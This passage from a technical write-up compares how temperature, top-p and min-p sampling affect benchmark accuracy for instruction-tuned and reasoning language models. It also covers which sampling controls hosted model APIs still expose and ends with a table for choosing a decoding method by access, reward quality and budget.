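*Min-k Sampling* describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. That is true over a very wide range, but the range that matters for factual writing is much narrower. The revised min-p paper includes results for Llama models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. These are their GSM8K scores in percent without any cut-off:

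| Model | Greedy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.6 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 28.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.7 | 76.4 | 74.0 | 64.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9 | 84.8 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 10.4 |

The larger models' scores barely drop at temperatures up to 0.5. At 1.0, the smallest model's score drops the most. Setting top-p to 0.9 raises the 8-billion-parameter model's score at a temperature of 1.0 from 75.2% to 80.4%, which recovers about half of its loss. A learned policy that starts from a temperature of 1.0 without a cut-off could therefore show a large gain by learning to use a standard setting.

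Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, can show the opposite pattern. The 2025 AutoDeco study by Wang and colleagues compared greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) with sampling at a temperature of 1. On mathematics, sampling scored 3.8 to 5.1 points higher for three of the four models and almost the same for the fourth. The greedy scores are rough because they come from one answer per question on small tests, but they still show that a temperature of 0 is not a safe default for these models.

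The best choice can also differ between models on the same questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, sampling raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 37.9% to 47.4% but lowered Llama-Nemotron-8B's from 51.0% to 44.9%. A team that changes models should therefore tune its settings again.

Wang's team suggest that accuracy depends less on sampling settings when answers are short, which would explain why AutoDeco helped Qwen3-30B less than the other models. Their results only partly support this. Qwen3-30B gained 0.2 points from sampling on the general benchmarks, but 3.8 points on mathematics, almost as much as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

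The choice of a fixed setting matters less for factual answers from documents, as Roig's tests showed, but it still justifies a short search. There is much less to gain beyond a well-chosen setting, except perhaps for long chains of reasoning.

### What commercial interfaces allow

Many developers cannot use a sampling policy because the strongest hosted models no longer let them choose the sampling settings. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

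With those three models, a policy could choose a temperature for each prompt only with reasoning switched off. The test therefore needs another baseline, the same model with reasoning on and no control over sampling, because a policy that gains two points has little value if reasoning would have gained ten.

Anthropic has gradually restricted which sampling settings developers can use with its models. In 2025, it told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists the removal of temperature, top-p and top-k among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates that model to April 2026. For the current models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings and warns that some values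 cause an error.

OpenRouter ignores the sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, which would be easier to notice. An experiment could therefore appear to compare five temperatures when every answer came from the same one. A quick check is to send one open-ended prompt 20 times at a low temperature and 20 times at a high one, then see whether the variety of answers changes.

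Value-guided decoding and policies that read hidden states need even more access. In practice, a team using either needs a model whose weights it can run itself.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes the team has already written a clear prompt. A reward is reliable if it agrees with human checks on text from the tuned system as well as on ordinary text.

| Access | Reward | Budget | What to try first |
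|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, no sampling settings | None | One answer per request | More reasoning effort, where the service offers it |
| Hosted model, no sampling settings | Reliable for complete answers | Several answers per request | Best-of-n with a small n |
| Hosted model, temperature and top-p | None or unreliable | Small | One fixed setting per task, chosen from a sample that people have checked |
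| Hosted model, temperature and top-p | Reliable | Thousands of scored answers | A tuned fixed setting, then a per-prompt policy with a few presets if requests vary widely |
| Own copy of the model | Unreliable | Any | A tuned fixed setting, with the remaining money spent on a better reward |
| Own copy of the model | Reliable enough to filter a large set of example texts | A short training run | AutoDeco, if one system handles many kinds of task |
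| Own copy of the model | Reliable and fast | Training, but little extra computation per request | A policy that changes the temperature at sentence breaks, as an experiment |
| Own copy of the model | Reliable, and good answers appear but are not the most common | Extra computation per request | Best-of-n, then value-guided decoding if complete answers cost too much |
| Own copy of the model | Reliable, with one goal that rarely changes | Training hardware and many requests | Retraining the weights |
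| Any | Correct answers never appear in repeated samples | Any | Source documents, or training the model to abstain where the weights are available |
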